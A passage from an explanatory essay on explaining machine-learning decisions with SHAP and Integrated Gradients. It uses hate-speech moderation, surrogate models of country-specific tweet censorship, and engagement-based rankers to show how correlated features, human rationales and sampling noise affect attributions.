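The audit's broader conclusion, that the services rely disproportionately on identity terms, is harder to establish from the SHAP results because they cover only errors. Suppose that "gay" adds 0.3 to the score of every harmless post containing it, and that a service flags 100 of 1,000 such posts. SHAP would rank the word high in all 100, but the word contributed just as much to the other 900, so it does not explain why only these 100 were flagged. The SHAP values for the errors would look the same if the word had added 0.3 to the scores of these 100 posts and nothing to the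 rest.

The sample also omits correctly flagged posts. Hate speech usually names its target, so an accurate classifier might also give weight to identity terms when they appear beside a threat or an insult. The researchers would have had to explain a sample of correct verdicts as well to show that reliance on these terms is specific to the errors. They explained only errors because SHAP requires many queries, but a few hundred correctly classified posts would have been a good use of some of those queries.

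The hand coding does not provide independent confirmation either, because the coders used the SHAP values to choose a category. If SHAP highlighted only the identity term in an otherwise neutral post, they recorded the error as bias against a mentioned group. If it gave "not" a large contribution to a miss, they recorded a problem with negation. An error in the attributions would carry over into the table of reasons. The agreement figures do not rule this out, because two coders who follow the same misleading highlight will agree with each other. Comparing their reasons with those of someone who coded the posts without the highlights would have shown how much SHAP influenced the result.

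### Meaning that is not in a single word

Token attributions are most informative when one or two words determine the score, but implicit hate speech often depends on how words combine. One sentence in ToxiGen claims that people's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin. None of its words is hateful alone, so a classifier has to combine several of them to recognise the claim. SHAP would then divide the credit among words such as "melanin", "skin" and "worth". The highlights would be accurate, but a moderator would still have to read the sentence to work out why it is hateful.

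The attributions show even less if the classifier misses the post. If the post scores 0.05 and a fully masked version scores 0.04, the attributions must add up to 0.01, however offensive the claim is. They may show that a positive word lowered the score, but they cannot show which meaning the model failed to detect, because that meaning contributed nothing to the score.

The dataset *HateMirage* (2026) instead explains subtle abuse in words, describing its target, intent and implication. The language models tested often gave a stock answer for the intent, such as "spreading hateful or fake narratives", when the post was sarcastic or mocked people's race. They also tended to pick a prominent noun as the target. Written explanations can therefore misrepresent the abuse as badly as highlighted words can.

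Reclaimed slurs cause a further problem because the post may not contain the information needed to judge them. Members of a group may use a slur affectionately among themselves, while an outsider may use the same words to insult them. If the classifier receives only the text, the score and the attributions are the same in both cases, as with the quoted insult in the two-feature example. Neither can show whether the classifier was right to react to the slur.

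Newer systems have not solved this problem. Perspective API is being phased out, and platforms are turning to large language models that receive the moderation policy as written instructions. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general-purpose language models and four systems made for moderation on reclaimed and derogatory uses of three slurs. Members of the communities concerned had labelled each use. No system reliably agreed with these labels, and all of them did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. They argue that definitions in the instructions cannot replace judgment about context.

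Some moderation models take the policy as input along with the post. Attributions computed only for the post hold the policy fixed, so they cannot show whether a different wording of the rule would have let the post through.

### Two methods, two pictures

Researchers who have access to the model can also use Integrated Gradients. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained a RoBERTa model on 20,000 comments from Civil Comments, a dataset of comments on news sites, and examined it with both SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The model was right about 94 per cent of 4,000 test comments, only slightly better than the roughly 92 per cent that a model that never flagged anything would have achieved. The trained model found 196 of the 316 toxic comments and wrongly flagged 118 harmless ones.

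Dhara and Sheth report that SHAP concentrated the credit on a few words, usually insults or political terms, while Integrated Gradients spread it more widely. They interpret the wider spread as sensitivity to context. In their Integrated Gradients example, the words with the largest attributions were "away", "war" and "to", which is hard to make sense of.

The difference between the methods may be real, but the examples are not a controlled comparison. The SHAP charts explain a toxic comment and a wrongly flagged one, while the Integrated Gradients attributions explain a different comment that the model correctly classified as harmless. A comment without insults has no obvious word for either method to give most of the credit to. Even on the same comment, the two methods can disagree without either being wrong, as they did for the removed post. A wide spread of credit could come from the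 model's use of context, the baseline or the path. Dhara and Sheth chose to study individual cases instead of testing faithfulness, so their study cannot show which method's attributions were closer to what the model did.

### Comparing highlights with people's reasons

Researchers often judge an attribution by comparing it with the words that people say made them consider a post hateful. The words people mark are called a rationale. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first hate-speech benchmark with rationales. Three crowdworkers labelled each of its 20,148 posts as hateful, offensive or normal. If most of them chose hateful or offensive, two or three people marked the words that could justify the label. They marked between five and six words on average, while the average post in the whole dataset has 23 words.

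Some of these rationales are one person's guess at another's reasons, because the people who marked the words were not always those who had chosen the label. Mathew and colleagues collected the posts by searching for words from lists of offensive terms, and left out posts with links, pictures or videos. The three most common words in the hateful rationales are all slurs or derogatory names for groups, and they appear in 30 per cent of the hateful posts. An explanation that only highlights slurs will therefore look plausible on much of this dataset, though it would do less well on the implicit hate in ToxiGen.

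Mathew and colleagues found that the most accurate model did not have the most plausible explanations. They trained BERT and a smaller recurrent network on both the labels and the rationales, which are the words people marked as reasons for their labels, and used the models' attention weights as explanations. BERT classified 69.8 per cent of the posts correctly and the recurrent network 62.9 per cent. But the recurrent network's attention matched the marked words much better, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.841 against BERT's 0.626. This score is 1 if every marked word ranks above every unmarked word.

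Later work often trains models to reproduce human rationales. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, trained a model to direct its attention to the words people had marked. Of the words it then highlighted, 93.5 per cent were also in the human rationales. One would expect a high figure after such training, and it does not show that the highlighted words determined the verdict.

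People also disagree about the reasons. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, discuss a HateXplain post that attacks supporters of immigration and "islamic culture refugees" as idiots, progressives and globalists. The three annotators marked:

- Annotator 1 (hate speech): illegal, immigration, islamic, liberal, progressives, globalists
- Annotator 2 (offensive): immigration, islamic, culture, refugees, idiot, liberal, progressives, globalists
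- Annotator 3 (hate speech): illegal, immigration, islamic, progressives, globalists

One measure of agreement between two annotators divides the number of words both marked by the number at least one marked. For this post, it is 0.83 for annotators 1 and 3 but 0.44 for annotators 2 and 3. The average for HateXplain is 0.35, so this post is not an extreme case. For a similar dataset of Brazilian Instagram comments, where two experts marked the words, it is 0.67.

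Researchers usually combine the rationales by keeping the words that most annotators marked. For this post, that leaves annotator 1's list and drops "idiot", although that word may well be why annotator 2 considered the post offensive rather than hateful. An attribution that gave "idiot" the most weight would then count as implausible, even if it matched annotator 2's reasoning. Muscato and colleagues recommend keeping the disagreement, for example by weighting each word by how many people marked it. Training on these softer rationales generally improved the match with human judgments, though not on every measure.

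### Why a plausible highlight can mislead

Suppose a classifier flags every post containing "Islamic" and ignores all other words. For the post about immigration, a faithful attribution gives "Islamic" all the credit, which looks reasonable because all three annotators marked that word too. But the same classifier would flag an advertisement for an exhibition of Islamic art. Comparing attributions with rationales would not reveal the problem, because rationales exist only for posts that people considered hateful or offensive, and in those posts people often mark the name of the group themselves. The bias that Hartmann and colleagues found could therefore pass a plausibility test.

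An explanation can also be plausible and wrong. If a faulty method highlighted "idiot" for this classifier, annotator 2 might approve, even though removing the word would not change the score. A moderator who saw the highlight would believe the score was based on the insult, and would have no reason to worry about the next harmless post that mentions Islam.

Muscato and colleagues' comparison of two training methods shows that attention can match people's choices better yet score worse on a measure of faithfulness. On HateXplain, using the standard combined rationales, the attention of a model trained with Eilertsen and colleagues' method scored 0.651 for matching people's choices, compared with 0.504 for a model trained with an older method. But deleting the highlighted words lowered the second model's confidence more, by 0.479 compared with 0.417. Another faithfulness measure favoured the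 first model, so the result does not establish which explanation was more faithful overall. It also concerns attention weights, which may behave differently from SHAP or Integrated Gradients.

### Explanations that fit some groups better than others

An average plausibility score can hide differences between the groups that posts attack. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, measured these differences for SHAP and Integrated Gradients on HateXplain. For a BERT model, Integrated Gradients scored 0.58 on posts about women but 0.47 on posts about refugees, using the same precision-recall measure as Mathew and colleagues. SHAP scores ranged from 0.45 for Arabs to 0.37 for Jewish people. The paper reports a gap of 0.08 for BERT under Integrated Gradients, but the group scores it gives differ by 0.11.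 Some groups, including refugees, have relatively few posts, so their averages are less certain.

They then changed how they trained the model. Some versions learned to predict the human rationales, and some had a penalty that made it harder to tell from the model's internal representation which group a post was about. The results for Integrated Gradients on RoBERTa were:

| Training | Plausibility | Gap between groups |
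|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.55 | 0.058 |
| Labels and rationales | 0.58 | 0.052 |
| Labels and group penalty | 0.56 | 0.036 |
| All three | 0.59 | 0.030 |

The rationales mainly made the explanations more plausible, and the penalty mainly made them more equal. SHAP showed the same pattern with lower scores throughout. A faithful attribution should score badly if the model relied on words that people would not mark, so the lower scores don't show that SHAP is the worse method.

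For the same reason, a gap between groups has several possible causes. The model may use cues that seem stranger to people in posts about refugees, the attribution method may work less well on those posts, or the annotators may have disagreed more about them. Only the first is clearly a problem with the model. The gap still matters to moderators, who would find the explanations harder to follow for some groups' posts than for others. But closing the gap does not show that the explanations have become more accurate. Talukdar and colleagues warn against confusing plausibility with faithfulness.

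### Explaining an imitation of the moderator

Hartmann and colleagues could send altered posts to the services they were studying. But researchers often have only a record of past decisions, so they train their own model, called a surrogate, to predict those decisions and explain that model instead. The surrogate's attributions apply to the original decision-maker only to the extent that both use the same information in the same way.

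In *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing*, Yadav, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied tweets that Twitter had withheld in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia between 2011 and 2020. They trained several language models to predict from a tweet's text where Twitter had withheld it. The best scored about 93 out of 100 on F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. They then ran SHAP on one of the two best models, a version of Pythia with a billion parameters, to find the names and words that most influenced its predictions for each country. These included the 2018 hearings on Brett Kavanaugh's appointment to the US Supreme Court for Germany and France, and a television series called "After Daesh" for Turkey.

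The text of a tweet may have had nothing to do with the decision to withhold it, so we can't conclude that Germany censored tweets about Kavanaugh. Yadav and colleagues took their list of tweets from Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer (2021). That paper, *A Dataset of State-Censored Tweets*, explains that Twitter withheld content in a country when that country's government sent a legal request. The dataset includes 4,301 accounts that Twitter withheld entirely, so everything they posted was hidden in the country concerned, whatever it was about.

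This probably explains some of the odd examples that Yadav and colleagues list, such as "what is the sense of this lol", withheld in Germany, and "In Brazil even the dogs are good at football", withheld in Russia. If a court had blocked an account for Nazi propaganda and its owner also wrote about Kavanaugh, the name "Kavanaugh" would help a surrogate predict that the tweets were withheld. SHAP would correctly credit the name for the prediction, even though no official had objected to it. The account's identity would get no credit because it was not one of the surrogate's inputs.

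*State & Geopolitical Censorship on Twitter (X)* (2025) provides a clearer case. It describes 38 Russian propaganda accounts, including Russia Today and Sputnik, that Twitter blocked throughout the EU and the UK in March 2022. The dataset contains 123,685 tweets that these accounts posted after the block. A surrogate could learn to recognise the tweets very accurately from their vocabulary and subjects. Attributions for its predictions would then show how these accounts write, but Twitter withheld each tweet because of who posted it.

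High accuracy does not solve this problem. If tweets from the same account are in both the training and the test data, a surrogate can score well by learning the account's favourite topics. Putting all of an account's tweets in either the training or the test data would make it harder to score well this way. Even a surrogate that matched every recorded decision could differ from the original system on other inputs. SHAP depends on such inputs because it runs the surrogate on masked tweets that no government or platform ever considered.

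Yadav and colleagues recognise part of the difficulty, concluding that censorship is predictable but "largely unexplained" and that no single method can reveal the reasons behind it. Their SHAP results are still useful as leads. Someone checking whether Germany had objected to tweets about Kavanaugh could look for the legal requests, or compare tweets about him from blocked accounts with similar tweets from accounts Twitter had not blocked.

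## What happens when features carry overlapping information?

Posts that many people see also tend to collect many likes, so a ranker can learn much of the same information from either count. Correlation measures this overlap from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. *A Study on the Characteristics of Douyin Short Videos* (2019) found a correlation of 0.91 between views and likes. *Shorts vs. Regular Videos on YouTube* (2024) found 0.85, but only 0.27 between views and comments. The overlap can also depend on which videos are compared. In *Beyond Views* (2017), a study of YouTube videos shared on Twitter, the rankings by views and by watch time had a correlation of 0.48 among the top 50 videos but only 0.08 among the top 500. In moderation, toxicity estimates and reports probably overlap too, since readers have more reason to report a toxic post.

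Overlap matters for SHAP because SHAP has to fill in a value for each absent feature. If a post's likes count as present and its views as absent, the question is whether to fill in views from any post or only from posts with a similar number of likes.

### Two value functions

Let x be the explained post, X a post drawn at random from the data, and S the set of present features. The two value functions are

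interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

where E means the average, x_S the explained post's values for the present features, and X_rest the random post's values for all the others. The interventional average covers all posts, and the conditional one covers only those that share the explained post's present values. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent.

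Suppose a ranker's score is f = x₁, the number of likes, and the ranker never reads x₂, the number of views. Both features follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and their correlation is 0.9. The post being explained has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, so it scores 1.

| Features present | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Likes | 1 | 1 |
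| Views | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The only difference is in the third row. Interventional SHAP ignores the post's views when it fills in the likes, so it uses the average number of likes, which is 0. Conditional SHAP uses the average for posts with x₂ = 1. For standard normal features, that average is the correlation times the known value, or 0.9 × 1. Averaging over the two possible orders gives

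interventional: likes (1 + 1) / 2 = 1, views (0 + 0) / 2 = 0

conditional: likes (1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.55, views (0.9 + 0) / 2 = 0.45

Conditional SHAP gives almost half the credit to views, a feature the ranker never reads. This is consistent with the dummy axiom, which applies to the value function, not the ranker's code. Views are not a dummy in the conditional game because adding them first raises the expected output from 0 to 0.9.

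Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the conditional values for any weighted sum β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ of two such features with correlation ρ:

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

φ₂ = β₂x₂ + (ρ/2)(β₁x₂ − β₂x₁)

Setting β₁ = 1, β₂ = 0 and ρ = 0.9 gives 0.55 and 0.45 again. With the same values, a post with average likes (x₁ = 0) but many views (x₂ = 1) gets an exactly average score, yet views get +0.45 and likes get −0.45. These attributions make sense as a statement about expectations, because a post with so many views would normally have more likes, but they are wrong as a description of what the ranker did with the view count, because the ranker ignores views.

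The removed post from earlier shows a milder version of the same effect. Suppose toxicity and reports are each 0 or 1 equally often in the background data and match in nine posts out of ten. Interventional SHAP attributes 0.23 to toxicity and 0.13 to reports. Conditional SHAP attributes 0.19 and 0.17, because each feature largely predicts the other.

### Posts that could not exist

Interventional SHAP has a different drawback. To estimate what a post's shares contribute when its view count is absent, the software may keep the post's 5,000 shares and take the view count from a post that nobody has seen. No real post has 5,000 shares and no views, so nothing in training ensures that the model's output for this combination is sensible, but SHAP still includes that output in its average.

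Such combinations are common when features are strongly correlated. In the example, about 95 per cent of real posts with x₂ = 1 have between 0.03 and 1.77 likes on the standardised scale. When interventional SHAP fills in likes for such a post, about 55 per cent of the values it draws are outside that range. Some combinations are impossible. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with a third feature computed as the product of the other two. A ranker that uses shares, views and shares per view has the same problem, because SHAP can replace the rate while keeping both counts.

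The attributions can therefore depend on model behaviour that never affects a real post. Suppose a platform accidentally stores the like count twice, so that x₁ = x₂ for every post. The models f = x₁ and f = 10x₁ − 9x₂ then give every real post the same score. For a post with both features at 1, interventional SHAP gives attributions of 1 and 0 for the first model, but 10 and −9 for the second. Conditional SHAP gives 0.5 and 0.5 for both models.

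Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested how much this matters. The data manifold is the region where realistic inputs lie. They generated 10,000 artificial data points, each with 20 features that normally took similar values. In the 1 per cent of points that were outliers, the first five features broke this pattern. The researchers trained a model that detected every outlier, and counted an explanation as correct if those five features got the five largest attributions. Interventional SHAP was wrong in a quarter of cases when the data had little noise and in two thirds when they had the most. Conditional SHAP was wrong far less often. Interventional SHAP made these errors because it filled in features from different points, which created new outliers.

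This is strong evidence against using interventional SHAP on models that detect unusual combinations of features, such as one a platform might use to detect purchased engagement from posts with many shares and few views. It is weaker evidence against using the method on an ordinary ranker, which may behave quite predictably on combinations that were not in its training data.

### What does "absent" mean?

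Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend interventional SHAP with a causal argument. They assume that an attribution should describe how a model's inputs affect its output. The inputs cause the output because the code computes the output from them, whatever the causal relations between likes and views in the world. Setting the like count in the code to a new value doesn't change the view count, so the other inputs should keep their usual distribution, as they do in the interventional value function. An input the code ignores must therefore get zero attribution.

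Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, treat an absent feature as one whose value we don't know. The value function should then be the best guess of the model's output given the features we do know, which is the conditional average under the usual squared-error measure. KernelSHAP instead fills in absent features as if they were independent of the known ones. Because features in real data are rarely independent, they consider this a poor approximation that can give "very wrong" explanations.

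Both arguments follow from their premises. Someone who knows only that the post has x₂ = 1 should guess a score of 0.9, and someone who edits x₂ in the ranker's input will see no change in the score. The disagreement is about whether to treat an absent feature as unknown or as replaced with another value.

The experiments on each side can't settle this, because each team tested the other's method against values that method isn't meant to compute. Aas and colleagues simulated data with ten correlated features and found an average error of 1.18 for KernelSHAP, compared with 0.20 for their best method, but they defined the true values as the conditional ones. Janzing and colleagues tested weighted sums and found larger errors for conditional SHAP. They defined the true attribution as a feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is the interventional value.

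Rozenfeld goes further than Janzing and colleagues and calls the conditional approach "fundamentally flawed" because it treats correlation as causation. In the example, if likes caused views, likes would get 1 and views 0. If views caused likes, views would get 0.9 and likes 0.1. The conditional values, 0.55 for likes and 0.45 for views, are the averages of the results under these two incompatible assumptions. This is a good reason not to read the conditional values as effects. The objection is weaker against Aas and colleagues, who can reply that the values describe the information the features carry about the score.

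### Does the right choice depend on the purpose?

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on whether an explanation should be "true to the model" or "true to the data". In their loan test, they replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features with average values, one after another, and measured the model's predicted log-odds of default. The log-odds fell much faster when they used the interventional ranking. This had to happen because the model's log-odds were a weighted sum of the features, so each feature's interventional value equals the drop in log-odds from resetting that feature to its average.

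They also used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They trained a Lasso model, which tends to pick a few features from each correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values, because conditional SHAP gave credit to relevant genes that the model had left out. But interventional SHAP did about as well when they replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which spreads its weights over correlated features. Training the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. A biologist can switch models like this, but someone explaining why a platform demoted a post has to explain the model the platform used.

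Kumar and colleagues are less optimistic and call the choice a "catch-22", because interventional SHAP relies on unrealistic inputs and conditional SHAP needs a model of how all the features relate to one another, with a separate distribution for every subset. Conditional values also depend on which features the analyst lists. Suppose a ranker multiplies affinity by likes, which are independent and each average 0. For a post where both equal 1, conditional SHAP gives each half the credit. If the analyst adds views to the list, and views always equal likes, affinity gets two thirds and likes and views get one sixth each, even though the ranker hasn't changed. A platform and an outside auditor could therefore publish different attributions for the same score because one of them listed a redundant feature.

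Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are not a general solution to measuring feature importance. Chen and colleagues answer that each version is meaningful in its proper context. That seems right for the choice of value function, but practical problems remain whichever version is justified. Conditional values require estimating the conditional distributions, and interventional values can depend on how the model scores unrealistic inputs, such as posts with 5,000 shares and no views.

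Researchers still disagree about whether to use conditional Shapley values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, two years after Rozenfeld advised against using it at all.

### Grouping features that move together

One compromise is to treat correlated features as a single player. If likes and views form a group called popularity, the group gets the full 1 in the first example under either value function. In the affinity example, affinity and popularity each get half, whether or not the analyst lists views. The software also takes the replacement values for likes and views from the same background post, so it never pairs one post's likes with another's views.

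Adding up the attributions of separate features can give a different result from attributing to them as a group. In the affinity example, the conditional values of likes and views add up to one third, but the group gets one half. *groupShapley* (2021) proves that the two procedures agree if the groups are independent and the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. The ranker in this example multiplies the groups, so it doesn't meet the second condition.

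Aas and colleagues explained a model that predicts mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. They sorted the features into 12 groups by correlation and added up the Shapley values in each group. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk the most under their conditional method was the group that lowered it the most under KernelSHAP, so adding up the values did not make the methods agree. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) shows that the interventional and conditional values of groups are close when the dependence between groups is weak, so most of the overlap needs to be within groups.

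Grouping works better for some features than for others. Views and likes can reasonably be grouped on Douyin and YouTube, but the YouTube figures don't justify adding comments. Watch time is a harder case, because *Beyond Views* found a correlation of 0.80 between the watch-time and view rankings of the top 100 music videos, but far lower figures for all videos. Grouping also leaves out detail that people may want. A creator who learns that popularity contributed 1 still doesn't know whether the ranker counts likes, views or both.

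### Keeping only realistic posts

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose to fill in features as interventional SHAP does but discard any result that is too unrealistic. Their method, ManifoldShap, uses the value function

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z ]

where "do" means setting the present features to their actual values without changing the others, and Z is the region of inputs that counts as realistic. In practice, a second model decides whether an input belongs to Z.

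Discarding inputs brings back some of the credit for unread features. In the likes example, when only views are present, interventional SHAP averages over all possible like counts and gets 0. Suppose that Z is the ellipse containing the most typical 95 per cent of posts. It excludes combinations of many views and few likes, so the average of the remaining like counts rises to 0.66. Views get half of that:

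| Value function | Likes (read by the ranker) | Views (not read) |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 1 | 0 |
| Restricted to the most typical 99.9% of posts | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Restricted to the most typical 95% of posts | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Conditional | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. They tested a similar model on 500 inputs. It used only one of two features, which had a correlation of 0.85. The unused feature received the larger attribution for 4 per cent of inputs with ManifoldShap and more than 30 per cent with conditional SHAP. Next, they changed the model so that it used this feature only outside the realistic region. The feature then received the larger attribution for more than half of the inputs with interventional SHAP and about 10 per cent with ManifoldShap, although it still had no effect on the model's output for realistic inputs.

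The method is a reasonable choice when a model behaves erratically on strange inputs, but it requires deciding what counts as realistic. A strict limit could exclude rare posts that matter, such as one that few people saw but many of those viewers reported.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) offers another compromise. It multiplies the model's output by the data density, a measure of how common the input is. Taufiq and colleagues object that this explains the product instead of the model. They construct a case in which the model depends on only one feature, but the multiplication cancels that feature's effect exactly, so its attribution is zero.

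### What can a reader infer about a ranking feature?

Suppose a platform reports an attribution of +0.45 for views. If it computed exact interventional SHAP values, the ranker's score must depend on views. Using this post's view count instead of one from the background data raised the score by 0.45 on average, with some of the other features set to the post's values and the rest filled in from the background data. If the platform used conditional SHAP, the ranker may not use views at all. In that case, learning the post's view count raises the expected score by 0.45 on average, across the different sets of other features one might already know.

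Frye and colleagues illustrate this second meaning. They trained models to predict whether people had taken LSD from ten facts about their use of other drugs, with a separate model for each of the 1,024 subsets of those facts. They then calculated Shapley values, using each model's accuracy as the value of its subset. These Shapley values agreed with the conditional values of a single model, averaged over the dataset. Conditional values for an accurate model thus show which features are informative about the outcome.

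A zero attribution can also be misread. If interventional SHAP gives a post's view count a zero, the count may just have been average. Even a zero for every post doesn't show that the model ignores the information in a feature. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict people's incomes, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The predictions stayed the same for 98.5 per cent of people, but the interventional importance of sex fell to zero. The zero correctly described how the network responded when someone changed that input. An auditor would be badly mistaken, however, to conclude that the network now treated men and women differently from before, since other features could stand in for sex. Conditional SHAP gave similar results for both networks.

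A moderation team could use this property to look for substitutes. If the author's region gets a large conditional attribution although the classifier never receives it, something the classifier does receive must be closely related to region. Comparing scores across regions would also reveal this relationship, as Chen and colleagues point out for similar cases, and would be easier to explain. For the more common question of what the code did with a particular input, interventional SHAP is the better default, as long as someone checks how the model behaves on the unrealistic combinations. Neither version shows what caused the post's views or reports.

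The reader also has to know which version of SHAP the software used, and the name "TreeSHAP" doesn't specify it. Kumar and colleagues classify the version based on training-example counts as conditional, but this version can't credit a feature that the trees never use. In the LSD test, its values roughly followed the interventional ones. In the ten-feature simulation by Aas and colleagues, it had about the same error as KernelSHAP.

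### Does Integrated Gradients avoid the problem?

Integrated Gradients gives no credit to features the model doesn't use. In the likes example, the ranker's slope for views is zero everywhere, so with a baseline of (0, 0), likes get 1 and views get 0. Interventional SHAP gives the same values, as would integrating the gradients along any other path from the baseline to the post.

The straight path used by Integrated Gradients can be more realistic than SHAP's combinations. Between a baseline post with no views or shares and a post with 10,000 views and 500 shares, every point has one share for every 20 views, so the path never includes a post with 500 shares and no views. But the path can include impossible posts if the ranker also uses shares per view. If that rate is 0 for the baseline and 0.05 for the actual post, the halfway point has 5,000 views, 250 shares and a rate of 0.025, although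 the true rate for those counts is 0.05. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) criticizes Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients more generally for implicitly treating features as independent along the path.

A combination of feature values can be unrealistic even when each value is valid separately. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) notes that a method can move every coordinate to a genuine genetic value and still produce a combination that nobody has. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) lists other variants, which use a generative model to keep the whole path close to real data.

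Even a realistic path solves only part of the problem. For the platform that stored its like count twice and the model f = 10x₁ − 9x₂, the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes only through points where x₁ and x₂ are equal, as they are for every real post. Integrated Gradients still attributes 10 to x₁ and −9 to x₂, because each slope measures the effect of changing one copy while the other stays fixed, which never happens in a real post.

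## Would the attribution come out the same a second time?

Suppose the author of a removed post appeals, and the platform explains the decision again a month later. The new attribution may differ from the old one even though the post is the same. The software may have drawn different random samples, the platform may have retrained the model, or an engineer may have switched to another method. More computation helps with only some of these changes:

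| What changes | Does more computation help? |
|---|---|
| The feature orders or coalitions that the software samples | Yes, the estimates approach the exact values |
| The background posts it draws from the same population | Yes, a larger sample gives a more precise average |
| The model, after retraining | Not for a single model, though averaging over many models gives a stable answer to a different question |
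| The attribution method | No, because the methods compute different quantities |

### Running SHAP twice on the same model

The two-feature example shows how sampling noise arises. With t = r = 0 as the baseline, toxicity gets 0.3 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, so its exact value is 0.45. If the software drew only one random order, half the time it would give toxicity 0.3 and reports 0.4, wrongly making reports look like the larger contributor. With n independent orders, the typical error is 0.15/√n, so halving it takes four times as many orders.

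Random sampling of the background posts also adds noise. In the earlier example with two equally common baselines, t = r = 0 and t = 1, r = 0, toxicity got 0.225 and reports got 0.325. But toxicity gets the larger attribution if seven or more posts in a random sample of ten have t = r = 0, which happens in about one sample in six. With 100 background posts, toxicity gets the larger attribution less than once in a thousand samples.

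Real models can need much larger samples. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran KernelSHAP five times on the same trained models, with a new sample of 100 background records each time. They trained a transformer on part of a dataset of 45,000 loan records and explained its predictions on the rest. The top-ranked feature differed in 42.9 per cent of comparisons between two runs. The dataset has ten features, so the limit of 1,024 coalitions covered every possible combination, and the differences almost certainly came from the background samples. On two datasets with fewer than 1,000 records each, the usual top feature ranked first in about 96 to 97 per cent of runs.

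The attributions changed little, but the order of the features changed because several had similar attributions. If likes get 0.21 and views get 0.20, for example, a small error can swap them. On the large loan dataset, explanations of confident predictions (above 0.9 or below 0.1) sometimes varied more than explanations of predictions near 0.5.

A larger background sample would help, but it takes more computation. With 100 background records, a single run on 9,000 loan applications took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. A common shortcut is to compress the background data into a few cluster centres. Hwang and colleagues found that this made repeated runs agree much better, but often on a different answer from the one the full training data gave. For a decision tree, the top three features differed from that answer by more than the researchers' threshold in 89 per cent of comparisons,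 against 6 per cent with random samples.

Fixing the random seed makes a result repeatable but not more accurate. It is better to run the software several times with different seeds and avoid ranking features whose attributions differ by less than the variation between runs. TreeSHAP does not sample feature orders, so it gives the same values every time for the same model and background data. For tree ensembles, the main concern is therefore that retraining the model may change the attributions.

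### Equally good models, different attributions

Consider two rankers that a platform might get by training twice on similar data:

first model: score = 0.8 × likes + 0.2 × views

second model: score = 0.2 × likes + 0.8 × views

As before, likes and views are standardised and have a correlation of 0.9. The two models' scores have a correlation of 0.96, and the models are equally accurate if the outcome the platform wants to predict depends equally on likes and views. A post with likes and views both at 1 scores 1 under either model. Interventional SHAP gives likes 0.8 and views 0.2 for the first model, and the reverse for the second. Conditional SHAP narrows the split to 0.53 and 0.47, but likes still get the larger share in the first model and views in the second.

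Researchers call the existence of many different but similarly accurate models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, define a more specific Rashomon property. It holds if, for any two features in a correlated group, one model gives the first feature more importance and another model gives the second feature more. They prove that no ranking of such features can be all of the following:

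- Faithful: if a model gives one feature more importance than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model.
- Complete: the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties. This is unrelated to completeness in the sense of attributions that add up to the change in output.

By the Rashomon property, there is one model that relies more on likes and another that relies more on views. A complete ranking must put one feature first, say likes. A stable ranking must then put likes first for both models, but a faithful ranking must put views first for the model that relies more on views, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful. The same argument works if the ranking puts views first. The researchers checked this theorem with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof.

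The theorem is correct, but it follows mostly from its definitions, since a single ranking cannot match two models that disagree. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge something close to this when they compare their result with Arrow's theorem about voting. The harder question is how often retrained models disagree in practice.

The claim in the paper's abstract that ranking correlated pairs "reduces to a coin flip" is true only when the features are also about equally important. In a dataset of tumour measurements, "worst perimeter" and "worst area" had a correlation of 0.98, and 48 per cent of 50 boosted-tree models ranked them in the less common order. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82, but only 2 per cent of the models ranked it in the less common order. In a set of loan records, the applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86 but never changed order, because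 age was about three times as important.

### How common is the problem?

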